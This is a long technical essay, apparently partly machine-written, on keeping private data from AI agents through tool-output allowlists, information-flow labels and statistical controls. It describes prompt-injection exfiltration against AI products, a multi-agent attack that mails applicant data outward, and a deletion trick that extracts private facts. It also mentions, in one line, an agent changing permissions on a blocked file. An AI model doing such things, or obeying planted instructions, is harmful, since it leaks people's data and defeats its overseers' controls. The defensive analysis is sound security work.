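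The best measurements of allowlists that grew too broad come from web browsers. A web page can load scripts, which are programs that run in the visitor's browser, from many hosts. An attacker who can insert text into the page may be able to add a malicious script. Content Security Policy (CSP) lets a site send the browser a list of approved hosts, and the browser refuses scripts from anywhere else.

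*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) studied the Content Security Policies in a Google search index of about 106 billion pages. The researchers removed duplicates and automatically checked the remaining 26,011 policies for known weaknesses. One weakness was an allowlisted host with a feature or library that an attacker could use to run their own code. These features were often harmless in themselves, so the hosts' owners had no reason to remove them.

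| Policies | Number | Attacker could bypass the policy | List contained an unsafe host |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 94.72% | 75.81% |
| Enforced and meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% | 79.17% |
| The strictest of these | 2,437 | 51.05% | 41.65% |

The 94.72% figure overstates how often the lists themselves failed. About 84% of all the policies permitted scripts written directly into the page, which usually removed the protection whichever hosts were listed. The strictest policies did not permit such scripts and had no wildcard that admitted every host, yet 41.65% of them still listed an unsafe host. This is better evidence against the lists, and it is a minimum because the automatic checks could find only some kinds of unsafe host.

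Longer lists were less secure because each host added risk. Very short lists were fairly safe, but the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies with 12 hosts, the median number. If each host independently had a 22% chance of being unsafe, about 95% of 12-host lists would contain at least one unsafe host. This is only a rough guide because real lists share many popular hosts.

Google had the same trouble with Google Maps Activities. Its developers began with a simple policy in February 2015 and made five major revisions that year to keep up with changes in the software. The list grew to 15 long addresses, at least one of which was unsafe.

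Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed replacing lists of hosts with nonces. A nonce is a random value that the site generates for a single use and attaches to each script its developers trust. The browser runs only scripts with the right value, which an attacker can't guess. The researchers also introduced `strict-dynamic`, a setting that lets a trusted script load others. Google Maps Activities switched to this method, and its developers had not changed the policy again by the time of the paper. Nonces still fail if an attacker can insert text inside a trusted script, much as an allowlist fails when private text appears inside an approved field.

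Nonces have since become more common. Report URI's *Ten years of web security* (2026) found them in 24.7% of 170,057 policies collected in June 2026, compared with 0.92% in the 2016 study, though the two samples differ. Only 1.6% of the 2026 policies used `strict-dynamic`, and 46.8% still included the setting that permits scripts written into the page. That setting is harmless in modern browsers when the policy also has a nonce. Report URI's *CSP at Google* lists Dropbox, Meta and Reddit among the organisations that use nonces.

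Old entries caused failures too. *Complex Security Policy*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, traced the policies of 10,000 popular sites through the Internet Archive. It found that attackers could get past lists that looked secure if those lists included misspelt or expired domains.

AI products have repeated these mistakes. In *12 posts tagged "content-security-policy"*, the programmer Simon Willison describes five cases, reported between 2023 and 2026, in which a product's CSP list let private data reach an attacker. The products included Google's Bard and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In four cases, the list allowed a domain with a service that outsiders could use to receive or forward data. In the fifth, Salesforce's Agentforce, the list still contained an expired domain. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* adds that the malicious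 instructions entered through a free-text description field that accepted 42,000 characters. The companies appear to have fixed all five problems.

A mistaken entry in an allowlist of tool output fields normally exposes only that field, whereas one unsafe host can defeat an entire CSP because an attacker can choose the weakest entry. If each of 12 approved fields had a 22% chance of being a mistake, the agent would receive an average of 2.6 fields it shouldn't, but the list would still withhold every field not on it.

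Other people can publish new things on a host, while a field such as `can_afford` holds one value that the lender's own code computes. The comparison is therefore closest for entries where other people can add new content, such as `note`, `extra`, `applicant.*` or an object from another company's service. The study isn't evidence against default-deny, because a browser with a nonce policy still refuses every script that nobody has approved. The site's developers approve individual scripts instead of whole hosts, much as a tool developer can approve and copy individual values instead of whole objects.

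Adding entries makes an allowlist more permissive but a denylist stricter, so a denylist fails when people stop adding to it. Even an overgrown allowlist is no worse than a denylist from the same reviewers if it names each field, because it withholds a new field such as `bank_balance` until somebody considers it. But an allowlist with a wildcard such as `applicant.*` passes every new applicant field, as a denylist would, and may also pass known sensitive fields that a denylist would have removed.

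### When the list is too tight

The allowlist for `get_applicant` withholds `rent`. If an officer needs the agent to discuss the rent with an applicant, the officer should ask the developers to add the field. But it may be quicker to paste the full record into the conversation, or to give the agent a general database tool that returns everything.

Adding `rent` to the list would expose one more field on every call, while each workaround exposes four (`rent`, `monthly_income`, `loan_limit` and `rent_share`). If officers use the workaround for more than a quarter of applicants, the tight list exposes more fields in total than the looser one. If income is more sensitive than rent, the looser list is safer even somewhat below that threshold.

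Nobody seems to have measured how often staff get around an output allowlist for an agent, but there is good evidence from hospitals about other access controls. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, along with 19 security and IT specialists. They concluded that workarounds were "the norm, rather than the exception". Because the rules got in the way of treating patients, whole hospital units shared a password taped to a device, and clinicians put foam cups over sensors that would otherwise have logged them out.

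Some of the obstacles resembled an allowlist that was too short. Junior doctors changed departments every 30 days and could lose access to a former patient's records while colleagues still needed their advice. In one case, a doctor couldn't find a drug on the hospital's list of available medicines and typed it into a free-text box. Nobody saw the order, and the patient lost half his stomach.

*Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* describes similar behaviour at two small Swedish hospitals, where staff posted passwords on walls and left a registration system logged in for everyone. In the interviews reported in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most staff denied sharing their login details, but five members of the support team said it happened. Staff usually shared them because they were short of time or had no free computer, and they doubted that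 sharing was worth the risk.

These studies mostly concern passwords and logins, so they can't predict how often a missing field would lead to a workaround. But they show that well-meaning staff will bypass a control that blocks urgent work, and that managers may not find out. Agents can also bypass controls, as DeepSeek-V4 did when it changed the permissions on a blocked file.

A denylist has an advantage here because it passes harmless new fields at once, so staff have fewer reasons to avoid it. The advantage disappears when the useful field is also sensitive. If officers need the exact income to answer a customer's question, a denylist that hides it gives them as much reason to avoid it as an allowlist would.

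A safer exception has to be easier to use than the workaround and expose less data. Nikolić and colleagues built one into their web agent. When the agent reported that it couldn't finish a task without text, it could request a specific passage, which the user had to approve first. This restored full performance on the GitLab tasks but made security depend on users checking each passage properly. The lender could similarly let an officer release `rent` for one applicant and record the request. If the record shows officers releasing `rent` every day, the developers should probably add it to the allowlist.

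## Derived values: what an output reveals about hidden data

If the allowlist already contains `rent_share`, adding `rent` reveals the income that the lender wanted to hide, even though the lender doesn't mind if the agent knows the rent. The agent can divide the rent of 1,200 by the rent share of 0.30 to get an income of 4,000.

`rent_share` is a derived value, an output that depends on hidden data. A developer can find derived values by running the tool on records that differ only in the hidden value and comparing the results. If Miller's income drops from 4,000 to 3,000, `loan_limit`, `rent_share` and `can_afford` all change, while `name` and `rent` stay the same. One comparison can miss a derived value, because `can_afford` would have stayed true if the income had risen to 5,000.

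### What one response can reveal

Derived values differ in how much they give away:

| Kind | What the agent receives | What it learns about Miller's income |
|---|---|---|
| Can be inverted | `loan_limit` | Exactly 4,000 (16,000 / 4) |
| Narrows the range | `rent` and `can_afford` | At least 3,600 (3 × 1,200) |
| Reveals only in combination | `rent` and an exact `rent_share` | Exactly 4,000 (1,200 / 0.30) |
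| Reveals only in combination, with rounding | `rent` and `rent_share` to two decimals | Between about 3,934 and 4,068 |
| Signal outside the fields | Miller's place in a list sorted by income | Between the incomes of the people above and below |

Rounding the share only partly hides the income. A rounded share of 0.30 could stand for anything from 0.295 to 0.305, so the income lies between 1,200 / 0.305 and 1,200 / 0.295, a range only about 130 wide.

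How much a field reveals also depends on what the agent already knows. If the agent knows only that local rents run from 800 to 2,000, a share of 0.30 means the income is between about 2,667 and 6,667. If the loan officer mentions the rent while asking a question, the agent can work out the income even though `rent` isn't on the allowlist.

Allowlists and denylists name fields, so they can't filter the order of rows. If `search_applicants` sorts its results by income, the order still shows how the applicants' incomes rank after the filter has removed every income. The lender can fix this by sorting by name. Counts can also reveal hidden values. If a search for people called Jo Miller reports "1 of 1 applicants earns over 3,900", the agent learns that this Jo Miller earns more than 3,900. A missing field can reveal income too. If the tool adds `hardship_plan` only for incomes below 2,500,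 an applicant without the field earns at least 2,500, and the lender has to withhold the field from everyone to hide this.

An agent can also reveal information by leaving text unchanged. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an outsider gives an agent a page of true and invented facts about someone and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but the entries it leaves are the true ones. The researchers tested the attack on an agent instructed to get consent before answering requests for information. It exposed 75.6% of the sensitive items, while earlier attacks, which asked for the information and faked consent, exposed at most 3.0%.

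### Measuring the leak

Min-entropy leakage measures how much an output helps somebody guess a hidden value in one try. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) defines the chance of a correct guess before and after seeing the output:

V(before) = max over *x* of *p*(*x*)

V(after) = sum over *y* of [max over *x* of *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the hidden value and *y* is the output. Before seeing anything, the best guess is the most likely income. Afterwards, the best guess is the most likely income among those that fit the output, and the formula averages over all the outputs that could occur. The leakage in bits is

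leakage = log₂ (V(after) / V(before))

so each bit doubles the chance of a correct guess.

Suppose the agent knows that the rent is 1,200 and that the income is equally likely to be any multiple of 100 from 2,000 to 8,300. There are 64 possible incomes, so the agent has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing the right one. If the tool always gives the same answer for the same income and can produce *k* different outputs, the chance rises to *k* in 64. The leakage is then log₂ *k*, a formula that holds only when all incomes are equally likely.

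| What the agent also receives | Different outputs | Chance of guessing the income | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.6% | 0 bits |
| `can_afford` | 2 | 3.1% | 1 bit |
| `rent_share` to two decimals | 36 | 56% | 5.2 bits |
| `loan_limit` | 64 | 100% | 6 bits |

The lender can't find the total leak by adding up the rows. `can_afford` and the rounded `rent_share` together leak 5.2 bits, not the sum of 6.2, because in this example the share already determines whether the applicant can afford the rent.

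The measure is also an average, which can hide a serious leak for a few people. Suppose a field called `minimum_earner` is true only for an income of exactly 2,000. It has two possible outputs, so it leaks 1 bit, the same as `can_afford`. But `can_afford` always leaves at least 16 possible incomes, while a true `minimum_earner` leaves only one. The lender should therefore also check the smallest number of incomes that any output leaves possible.

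Another common measure, mutual information, uses Shannon entropy to compare the uncertainty before and after seeing the output. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) notes that Shannon entropy and min-entropy agree when all values are equally likely. Min-entropy leakage has the advantage here of translating directly into a chance of guessing the income.

### Why a denylist can't keep up

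To hide the income with a denylist, the lender has to block every output that depends on it. There is no end to the possible outputs. Even with only 64 incomes, a developer could define 2⁶⁴ different yes-or-no fields, or about 18 quintillion, and all but two of them would reveal something. (The exceptions are the field that is always true and the one that is always false.)

The denylist needs to name only the fields that the tool returns, so it could still be short. But fields like `loan_limit` are hard to recognise, because neither a name filter nor a search for 4000 would catch them. Somebody has to read the code behind each field, and do so again whenever a colleague adds a field or changes a formula.

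An allowlist withholds a new derived field until somebody approves it. But a reviewer who thinks `rent_share` is harmless will approve it, just as they would leave it off a denylist.

### Approving fields as a set

Even a careful reviewer can make this mistake by considering one field at a time. In January the developers approve `rent_share` because a ratio alone doesn't reveal the income. In March they approve `rent` because it isn't sensitive. Each decision looks reasonable, but the two fields together reveal the income.

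Small leaks can add up in the same way. Suppose the lender offers ten loans, each with its own minimum income, and the record has a yes-or-no field for each one. Any single field leaks 1 bit, but together they sort applicants into 11 income bands, which is 3.5 bits. Some bands may be very narrow. If one loan requires 4,000 and another 4,100, an applicant who qualifies only for the first earns between 4,000 and 4,099.

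The lender should therefore judge the approved fields as a set, and judge the whole set again when somebody proposes adding a field. The function below automates part of this. It assumes a test version of the tool, `filtered_get_applicant`, that takes invented values and applies the proposed allowlist.

```python
import json
from collections import defaultdict

def group_incomes(incomes, rent=1200):
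    groups = defaultdict(list)
    for income in incomes:
        result = filtered_get_applicant(rent=rent, monthly_income=income)
        groups[json.dumps(result)].append(income)
    return list(groups.values())
```

With `name` and `can_afford` on the allowlist, the 64 incomes fall into two groups, of 16 and 48, and the agent can't tell apart the incomes within a group. Adding `rent` doesn't change the groups. Adding the rounded `rent_share` produces 36 groups, 22 of which contain a single income.

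Because the function compares whole results, it also detects missing fields, changed error messages and, in lists, changes in row order. Developers need to hold timestamps and request numbers constant first, or every result will look different. They should also repeat the test with other rents. They don't need to test every combination of approved fields. Extra fields can only split the groups further, so if the complete set is safe, any part of it is too.

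The function holds the rent constant, as if the agent knew it, so it flags `rent_share` even when `rent` isn't on the allowlist. This is a sensible precaution because loan officers often mention the rent. But the test covers only the hidden values the developers think to vary. It won't show that a field depends on the applicant's health unless somebody runs it with different diagnoses.

### Labels that follow the data

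A system can mark derived values automatically instead of relying on people to recognise them. In label propagation, a technique from information-flow control, each value carries a label that specifies who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the restriction. ADEPT, a time-sharing system that System Development Corporation built in the late 1960s, did this for files. It tracked the classification of all the data that went into a file and gave the file the highest of those classifications.

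Dorothy Denning put the idea in general form in a 1976 paper on a "lattice model" of secure information flow. The labels have an order, from less to more restrictive, and any two of them have a join, which is the least restrictive label that respects both. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the rule for a value *z* computed from *x* and *y* as

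ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

where ℓ is the label and ⊔ is the join. If the only labels are "public" and "secret", *z* is secret whenever *x* or *y* is. If each label is a list of permitted readers, the join keeps only the readers who are on both lists. Applied to the lender's record, the rule gives these labels:

| Value | Computed from | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `rent` | – | Officer's agent, underwriter |
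| `monthly_income` | – | Underwriter |
| `loan_limit` | `monthly_income` | Underwriter |
| `rent_share` | `rent`, `monthly_income` | Underwriter |
| `can_afford` | `rent`, `monthly_income` | Underwriter |

The filter now needs only one rule, to send the agent only the values it may read. It withholds `loan_limit` and `rent_share` even if nobody has recognised the risk, and it will withhold any field that a developer later computes from the income. It also withholds `can_afford`, the one derived value the lender wants the agent to have, so the lender will need a way to make exceptions.

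Lahjouji and Colaco compared the main ways to protect private data in agents. They judged that only information-flow control covers both facts that emerge from combining several responses and facts that somebody can infer over a session.

### FIDES and CaMeL

Propagating labels inside `get_applicant` is fairly simple because the tool is ordinary code, and a developer can see which inputs each output uses. It is harder once a result reaches a language model, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context the model used for an answer. Two designs from 2025 address this by keeping restricted data away from the model that makes the plan.

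Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, which Microsoft developed. It handles a tool result in four steps:

1. The tool attaches labels to the JSON result, either one for the whole result or one for each field.
2. FIDES compares each label with the label of the agent's context. If a field is more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
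3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, have an isolated second model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it adds its label to the context.
4. Before a tool sends data anywhere, FIDES checks that the recipients may read it.

With a similar system, the lender's agent could forward Miller's income to an underwriter without seeing the figure, if the lender removed the option to open the variable. A plain field filter can't do this because it deletes the value.

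CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from data more strictly. Before any data arrive, one model reads the user's request and writes a Python program to carry it out. A second model can read the data but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

Researchers have mostly tested both designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which some of the data contain planted instructions. Costa and colleagues measured the share of tasks that agents running GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

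| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policy checks, without variables | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent. None succeeded against the agents with policy checks, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. Using variables recovered much of the lost performance except in travel, where GPT-4o often used them incorrectly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

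CaMeL has shown a similar tradeoff. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and found that turning on the policy checks cut task completion from 66.7% to 37.5%.

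These figures are better evidence of label tracking's drawbacks than of how well it protects derived values. The attacks were designed to make an agent do something harmful, and none tested what a reader could work out from a permitted answer. In the FIDES tests, the system hid fields because they came from untrusted sources, never because they were confidential.

The drawbacks of label tracking also look smaller when compared with human approval. Kolluri and colleagues point out that an agent without label tracking would normally need a person to approve every action with real consequences. They built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that tells the agent about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With o3-mini, Prudentia finished 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before each consequential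 action.

### Where labels get lost

A system can lose track of a label when a secret affects which lines of a program run. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL had this weakness, using a trick that researchers have known since the 1970s. Here it is adapted to the lender's tool:

```python
can_afford = True
too_low = True
if monthly_income >= 3 * rent:
    too_low = False
if too_low:
    can_afford = False
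```

Suppose the system labels a variable as secret only when a line that depends on a secret changes it. Miller's income is high enough, so the fourth line runs and `too_low` becomes false and secret. The last line is then skipped, so `can_afford` keeps its original public label even though its value depends on the income. For an applicant with a low income, the fourth line doesn't run, so `too_low` stays true and public, and `can_afford` becomes false and public. In both cases, the agent gets the correct value of `can_afford`, but the system wrongly labels it public.

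Sorting rows by income is similar. The program uses the incomes to order the rows, even though it doesn't copy them into the output.

Costa and colleagues deliberately leave this kind of leak open in FIDES. Their guarantee covers data that the agent copies or computes and then sends, but not what an observer could infer from its choice of tools. If an agent reads a diagnosis and then books an appointment at a cancer clinic, the booking reveals the diagnosis even if the text of the booking doesn't mention it. The researchers argue that a stronger rule would in effect ban any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret.

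Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language that also tracks the influence of decisions. They gave a computer-checked proof that secrets can't affect public results in this language, except by affecting whether a program finishes. Randori, their agent written in the language, completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file.

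Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated all the text as a trusted request, including a command an attacker had planted in the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The lost label here was "untrusted", but a secret pasted into plain text would lose its label the same way. The researchers' solution is to send instructions and data through separate channels, so the data keep their labels.

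### When everything becomes secret

The usual objection to label propagation is that labels spread until the system restricts everything. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this "label explosion". A language model mixes everything in its context, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs. If each tool result has a 5% chance of containing a secret, an agent that reads 50 results has about a 92% chance of reading at least one secret (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), after which everything it writes counts as secret.

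Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that each new piece of data an agent reads either leaves the agent's label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. An agent that has read Miller's income can therefore lose permission to email anyone outside the underwriting team, even about office opening hours.

Shim and colleagues measured this problem with their system, FlowSeal, which labels a person's private records and anything the agent derives from them. When the agent tries to send something to an unapproved recipient, a separate model compares it with the protected records and blocks it if any part derives from them. With this check, the agent fulfilled 72.4% of ordinary requests, and attacks exposed at most 3.3% of sensitive items. When the researchers replaced the check with an automatic refusal, the agent fulfilled no requests. This result is extreme because every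 recipient in that test was unapproved and nobody responded to requests for permission, but it shows that the agent could not have done its job there with labels alone.

One remedy is to keep secrets out of the main context. FIDES does this with variables. APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, lets an agent start a temporary copy of itself that reads the restricted data and returns a short structured answer.

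Another is to estimate how much a secret influenced each output. *GIF* (2026) scores how much each labelled piece of text influences the agent's next action, then gives the most influential pieces to a second model, which allows or refuses the action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each source, much like the leakage measure above. Estimates would restrict far less than the join, but they can be too low. If the starting labels are right and the tracking is complete, the join can err only by being too strict.

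### Releases as an allowlist

Neither remedy gives the agent `can_afford`, which really does depend on the income. For that the lender needs declassification, a deliberate decision to release a value computed from sensitive data. It could keep a list of approved releases:

```json
{
  "can_afford": {
    "reads": ["rent", "monthly_income"],
    "rule": "rent <= monthly_income / 3",
    "type": "boolean",
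    "readers": ["officer_agent"]
  }
}
```

This is an allowlist that applies default-deny to derived values, so anything computed from the income stays hidden unless it is on the list. Like an approval tied to a fingerprint of the code, each entry covers a particular calculation, not just a name. If a developer changes the rule to return the applicant's shortfall, the approval no longer applies. Unlike a field allowlist, this list doesn't need entries for harmless fields. If the database team adds `preferred_language` and labels it as readable by the agent, the field passes immediately.

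Kravchenko and colleagues built APPA around approved exceptions of this kind. An administrator can register somebody with the authority to permit one exact tool call, or a program that produces a cleaned version of some data. When APPA blocks a call, it lists the registered steps that would make the call acceptable, but the agent can't invent new ones. In tests on 20 simulated business tasks, agents with APPA completed 87 to 91% of runs, and none of the attacks in 600 runs succeeded. When the researchers removed the suggested steps from the agent running GPT-5.6 Luna, its completion rate fell from 88% to 35%. They designed both the tasks and the policies, so the benefit might be smaller in a real office, but the drop suggests that a labelled system relies heavily on approved exceptions to stay usable.

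A value's small size is not enough reason to release it. Costa and colleagues' design allows a policy to accept a true-or-false answer because it carries at most one bit. That helps against planted instructions, but one bit is enough to reveal whether Miller has cancer. Kravchenko and colleagues take the stricter view that checking a value's type "declassifies nothing". The lender should approve `can_afford` because it has decided that officers may know the answer, and the answer's small size is a secondary benefit.

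Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia, arguing that whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation. Prudentia instead asks a person to approve the individual tool call. That suits an unusual request, such as sending Miller's payslip to a solicitor. For a calculation the lender runs hundreds of times a day, a standing approval is more practical, and people who have to click "approve" that often tend to stop reading the requests.

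Labels still leave a choice between an allowlist and a denylist for the original data. When the database team adds `bank_balance`, the system needs a rule for handling it until somebody labels it. In Garby and colleagues' language, a value without a label counts as public, so `bank_balance` and everything computed from it would pass. APPA marks such data as unknown and blocks any sensitive action that depends on it until an approved program assigns a label. The lender should likewise treat unlabelled columns as secret.

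The releases also need approval as a set, for the same reason that fields do, and the lender can use `group_incomes` to test them. But the test covers only one response at a time, so it would pass `can_afford` without showing what an agent could learn by asking the same question with many different rents.

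## What repeated calls and several tools reveal together

Loan officers may also want to know whether an applicant could afford a different home, so the lender might give the agent a new tool, `check_rent`. It takes an applicant's identifier and a monthly rent and returns one approved field, `can_afford`. As before, the field is true when the income is at least three times the rent. Each answer leaks at most 1 bit about the income, but the agent now chooses the rent and can call the tool any number of times.

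### Twelve approved answers

Suppose the agent knows only that Miller's income is a whole number below 12,288 (3 × 4,096, which halves evenly). The agent first asks about a rent of 2,048, then repeatedly asks about the middle of the remaining range.

| Call | Rent | `can_afford` | Incomes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | false | 0 to 6,143 |
| 2 | 1,024 | true | 3,072 to 6,143 |
| 3 | 1,536 | false | 3,072 to 4,607 |
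| 4 | 1,280 | true | 3,840 to 4,607 |
| 5 | 1,408 | false | 3,840 to 4,223 |
| 6 | 1,344 | false | 3,840 to 4,031 |
| 7 | 1,312 | true | 3,936 to 4,031 |
| 8 | 1,328 | true | 3,984 to 4,031 |
| 9 | 1,336 | false | 3,984 to 4,007 |
| 10 | 1,332 | true | 3,996 to 4,007 |
| 11 | 1,334 | false | 3,996 to 4,001 |
| 12 | 1,333 | true | 3,999 to 4,001 |

Twelve yes-or-no answers can tell apart 2¹² = 4,096 ranges, each 3 wide, so the same search works for any applicant.

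Each of the twelve responses held one approved true-or-false value, so it would pass the allowlist, the type check and the closed schema. A system that labels derived values would also allow it, because the lender has approved the release of `can_afford`.

The search can also happen without an attacker. An officer might ask for the highest rent Miller can afford, and an agent that had only `check_rent` would sensibly search for the answer this way and report 1,333. Anyone who knows the rule can multiply that by three to estimate Miller's income.

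The lender can limit what repeated calls reveal, without keeping any history, by restricting which rents the agent can check. If `check_rent` accepts only multiples of 250, the income thresholds are 750 apart, and no number of calls can place Miller's income more precisely than 3,750 to 4,499. The lender could also have the tool read the rent from the application, so that the agent can check only one rent, provided it can't edit the application. To test either design, the developers can run `group_incomes` on the answers to every permitted rent at once.

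### Totals that reveal one person

Researchers met this problem in the 1970s in statistical databases, which answer questions about groups while hiding the individuals in them. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish "inference controls", which guard against carefully designed series of questions, from controls on access and data flow. A tool that returns counts or averages to an agent raises the same problem, even if `count` and `average_income` are the only fields on its allowlist.

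The obvious precaution is to refuse questions about very small groups. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker* how to get round it. In their example, a database holds the salaries of 12 university employees and answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. Without the upper limit, a questioner could work out one person's salary by subtracting the total for the other 11 from the total for all 12.

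The questioner wants the salary of an employee called Dodd, a female professor of computer science. Asking about female computer science professors fails because Dodd is the only one. But the database answers two questions about larger groups:

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Women who are not computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference (Dodd) | 1 | $15,000 |

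The second group is a tracker, a permitted group that helps calculate a forbidden answer. This one works only for Dodd, and the questioner had to know some facts about Dodd to build it. A general tracker works for anyone in the database. If the minimum group size is *k* and the database holds *n* people, any group of 2*k* to *n* − 2*k* people can serve as a general tracker.

The seven men in the example are a general tracker. The questioner asks for the total salary of everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor ($119,000), then of everyone who is either a woman or a female computer science professor ($90,000). Together, these totals count Dodd, the only female computer science professor, twice and everyone else once. The questioner then adds the totals for men and for women to get the total for all 12 employees ($194,000). Subtracting this from the sum of the first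 two answers leaves Dodd's salary, $15,000.

Raising the minimum doesn't help much. When the database answered only questions about groups of 4 to 8 people, no general tracker existed. A related method using two overlapping groups still recovered Dodd's $50 political donation from four totals. If the lender had 20,000 applicants and a minimum group of 100, any characteristic shared by 200 to 19,800 of them would be a general tracker. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe size limits could make the statistics useless without protecting the records.

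A minimum group size still blocks a direct question about one person's income, so an agent is less likely to reveal it by accident. But the lender also loses the statistics for its smallest branches.

Trackers depend on groups that overlap heavily, so another option is to limit the overlap. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, studied totals that each cover exactly *k* people, where no two groups share more than *r* of them. They proved that a questioner who already knows *l* of the values needs at least

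1 + (*k* − *l* − 1) / *r*

questions to work out another one exactly. With groups of 100, an overlap of at most 10 and no values known in advance, that is 10.9, so ten questions are safe from this attack. But the database has to store every group that anyone has asked about and compare each new one with it. It would also have to refuse an officer who asked for the same branch's average income every month, because nearly all the applicants would be the same.

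A fixed menu of statistics can still reveal individual records. Dobkin and colleagues describe a database of nine political donors that gives out only 12 totals, by industry, party, region and similar categories. Each total covers three donors, yet anyone with all 12 can calculate what every donor gave. The lender therefore has to test the statistics on a menu together, as it does approved fields.

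### Many approximate answers

If exact totals are dangerous, the tool could return approximate ones. Dinur and Nissim's *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003) studies how much error is needed to protect privacy. In their model, each person has one secret bit, such as whether they have missed a loan payment. A questioner names a group, and the database returns roughly how many people in it have missed one.

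Suppose the lender has 100 applicants and each count may be wrong by up to 5 in either direction. A questioner who asks about every possible group can work out the secret for at least 80 of them. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the method:

1. The questioner collects the approximate count for every group.
2. They look for any list of secrets that would put every count within 5 of the reported one. The true list does, so at least one exists.
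3. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about more than 20 applicants. Then it either wrongly includes more than 10 people or wrongly omits more than 10.
4. For the group made up of exactly those people, the true count and the candidate's count differ by more than 10. The reported count is within 5 of the truth, so it is more than 5 away from the candidate's count, which rules the candidate out.

With 100 applicants there are 2¹⁰⁰ groups, far too many to ask about. Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical because it needs only a number of random groups roughly proportional to the number of people, and an ordinary optimisation method then finds the secrets. But it needs more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of the number of people. For 20,000 applicants the square root is about 141, so counts with errors far below that would be at risk. An agent that writes programs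 to call its tools could ask the tens of thousands of questions required, which an officer would never do.

Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook's summary of these results: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." The attacks also work in practice. Some of the same researchers reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system that was supposed to prevent such attacks while adding relatively little noise. In 2018 the US Census Bureau demonstrated a larger reconstruction, which led it to change how it protected the 2020 census.

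The lender can make such attacks harder by restricting which groups the agent may define. Counts by income band, for example, are easier to protect than counts for arbitrary groups. The lender could also calculate each answer from a random sample of the group, as Denning proposed, so that the questioner can't control exactly who is included. The relative sampling error shrinks as the group grows, so statistics about large groups stay useful.

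Preventing reconstruction is a weak protection, though. Cohen and colleagues point out that a database could delete half its records at random and answer every question from the rest. No questioner could then recover three-quarters of the secrets, but the answers might reveal everything about the people whose records remained.

### Query budgets and differential privacy

A query budget limits how many answers a reader can get. For `check_rent`, *q* answers can distinguish at most 2^*q* ranges, so three calls would leave the agent with a range of 1,536 if it halved the possibilities each time. The limit is easy to explain and enforce, but it is crude. An agent that uses its three calls on a mistaken search can't then ask about the home that Miller wants to rent. And if two officers have separate budgets of six calls each, the second officer's agent can continue where the first one stopped.

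For statistics about groups, differential privacy gives the budget a more precise meaning. A system is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any answer. In symbols,

P(answer from *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from *D*′)

for every possible answer and any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. Suppose somebody thinks there is an even chance that Miller's record is in the database. With ε = 1, the answer can raise that chance to at most 73%.

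The system does this by adding random noise, and the ε values of successive answers add up. The table shows what happens when a tool spreads a total budget of ε = 1 over different numbers of counts, using the standard noise distribution (Laplace) and simple addition.

| Counts the tool may return | ε for each | Average error in each count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 |

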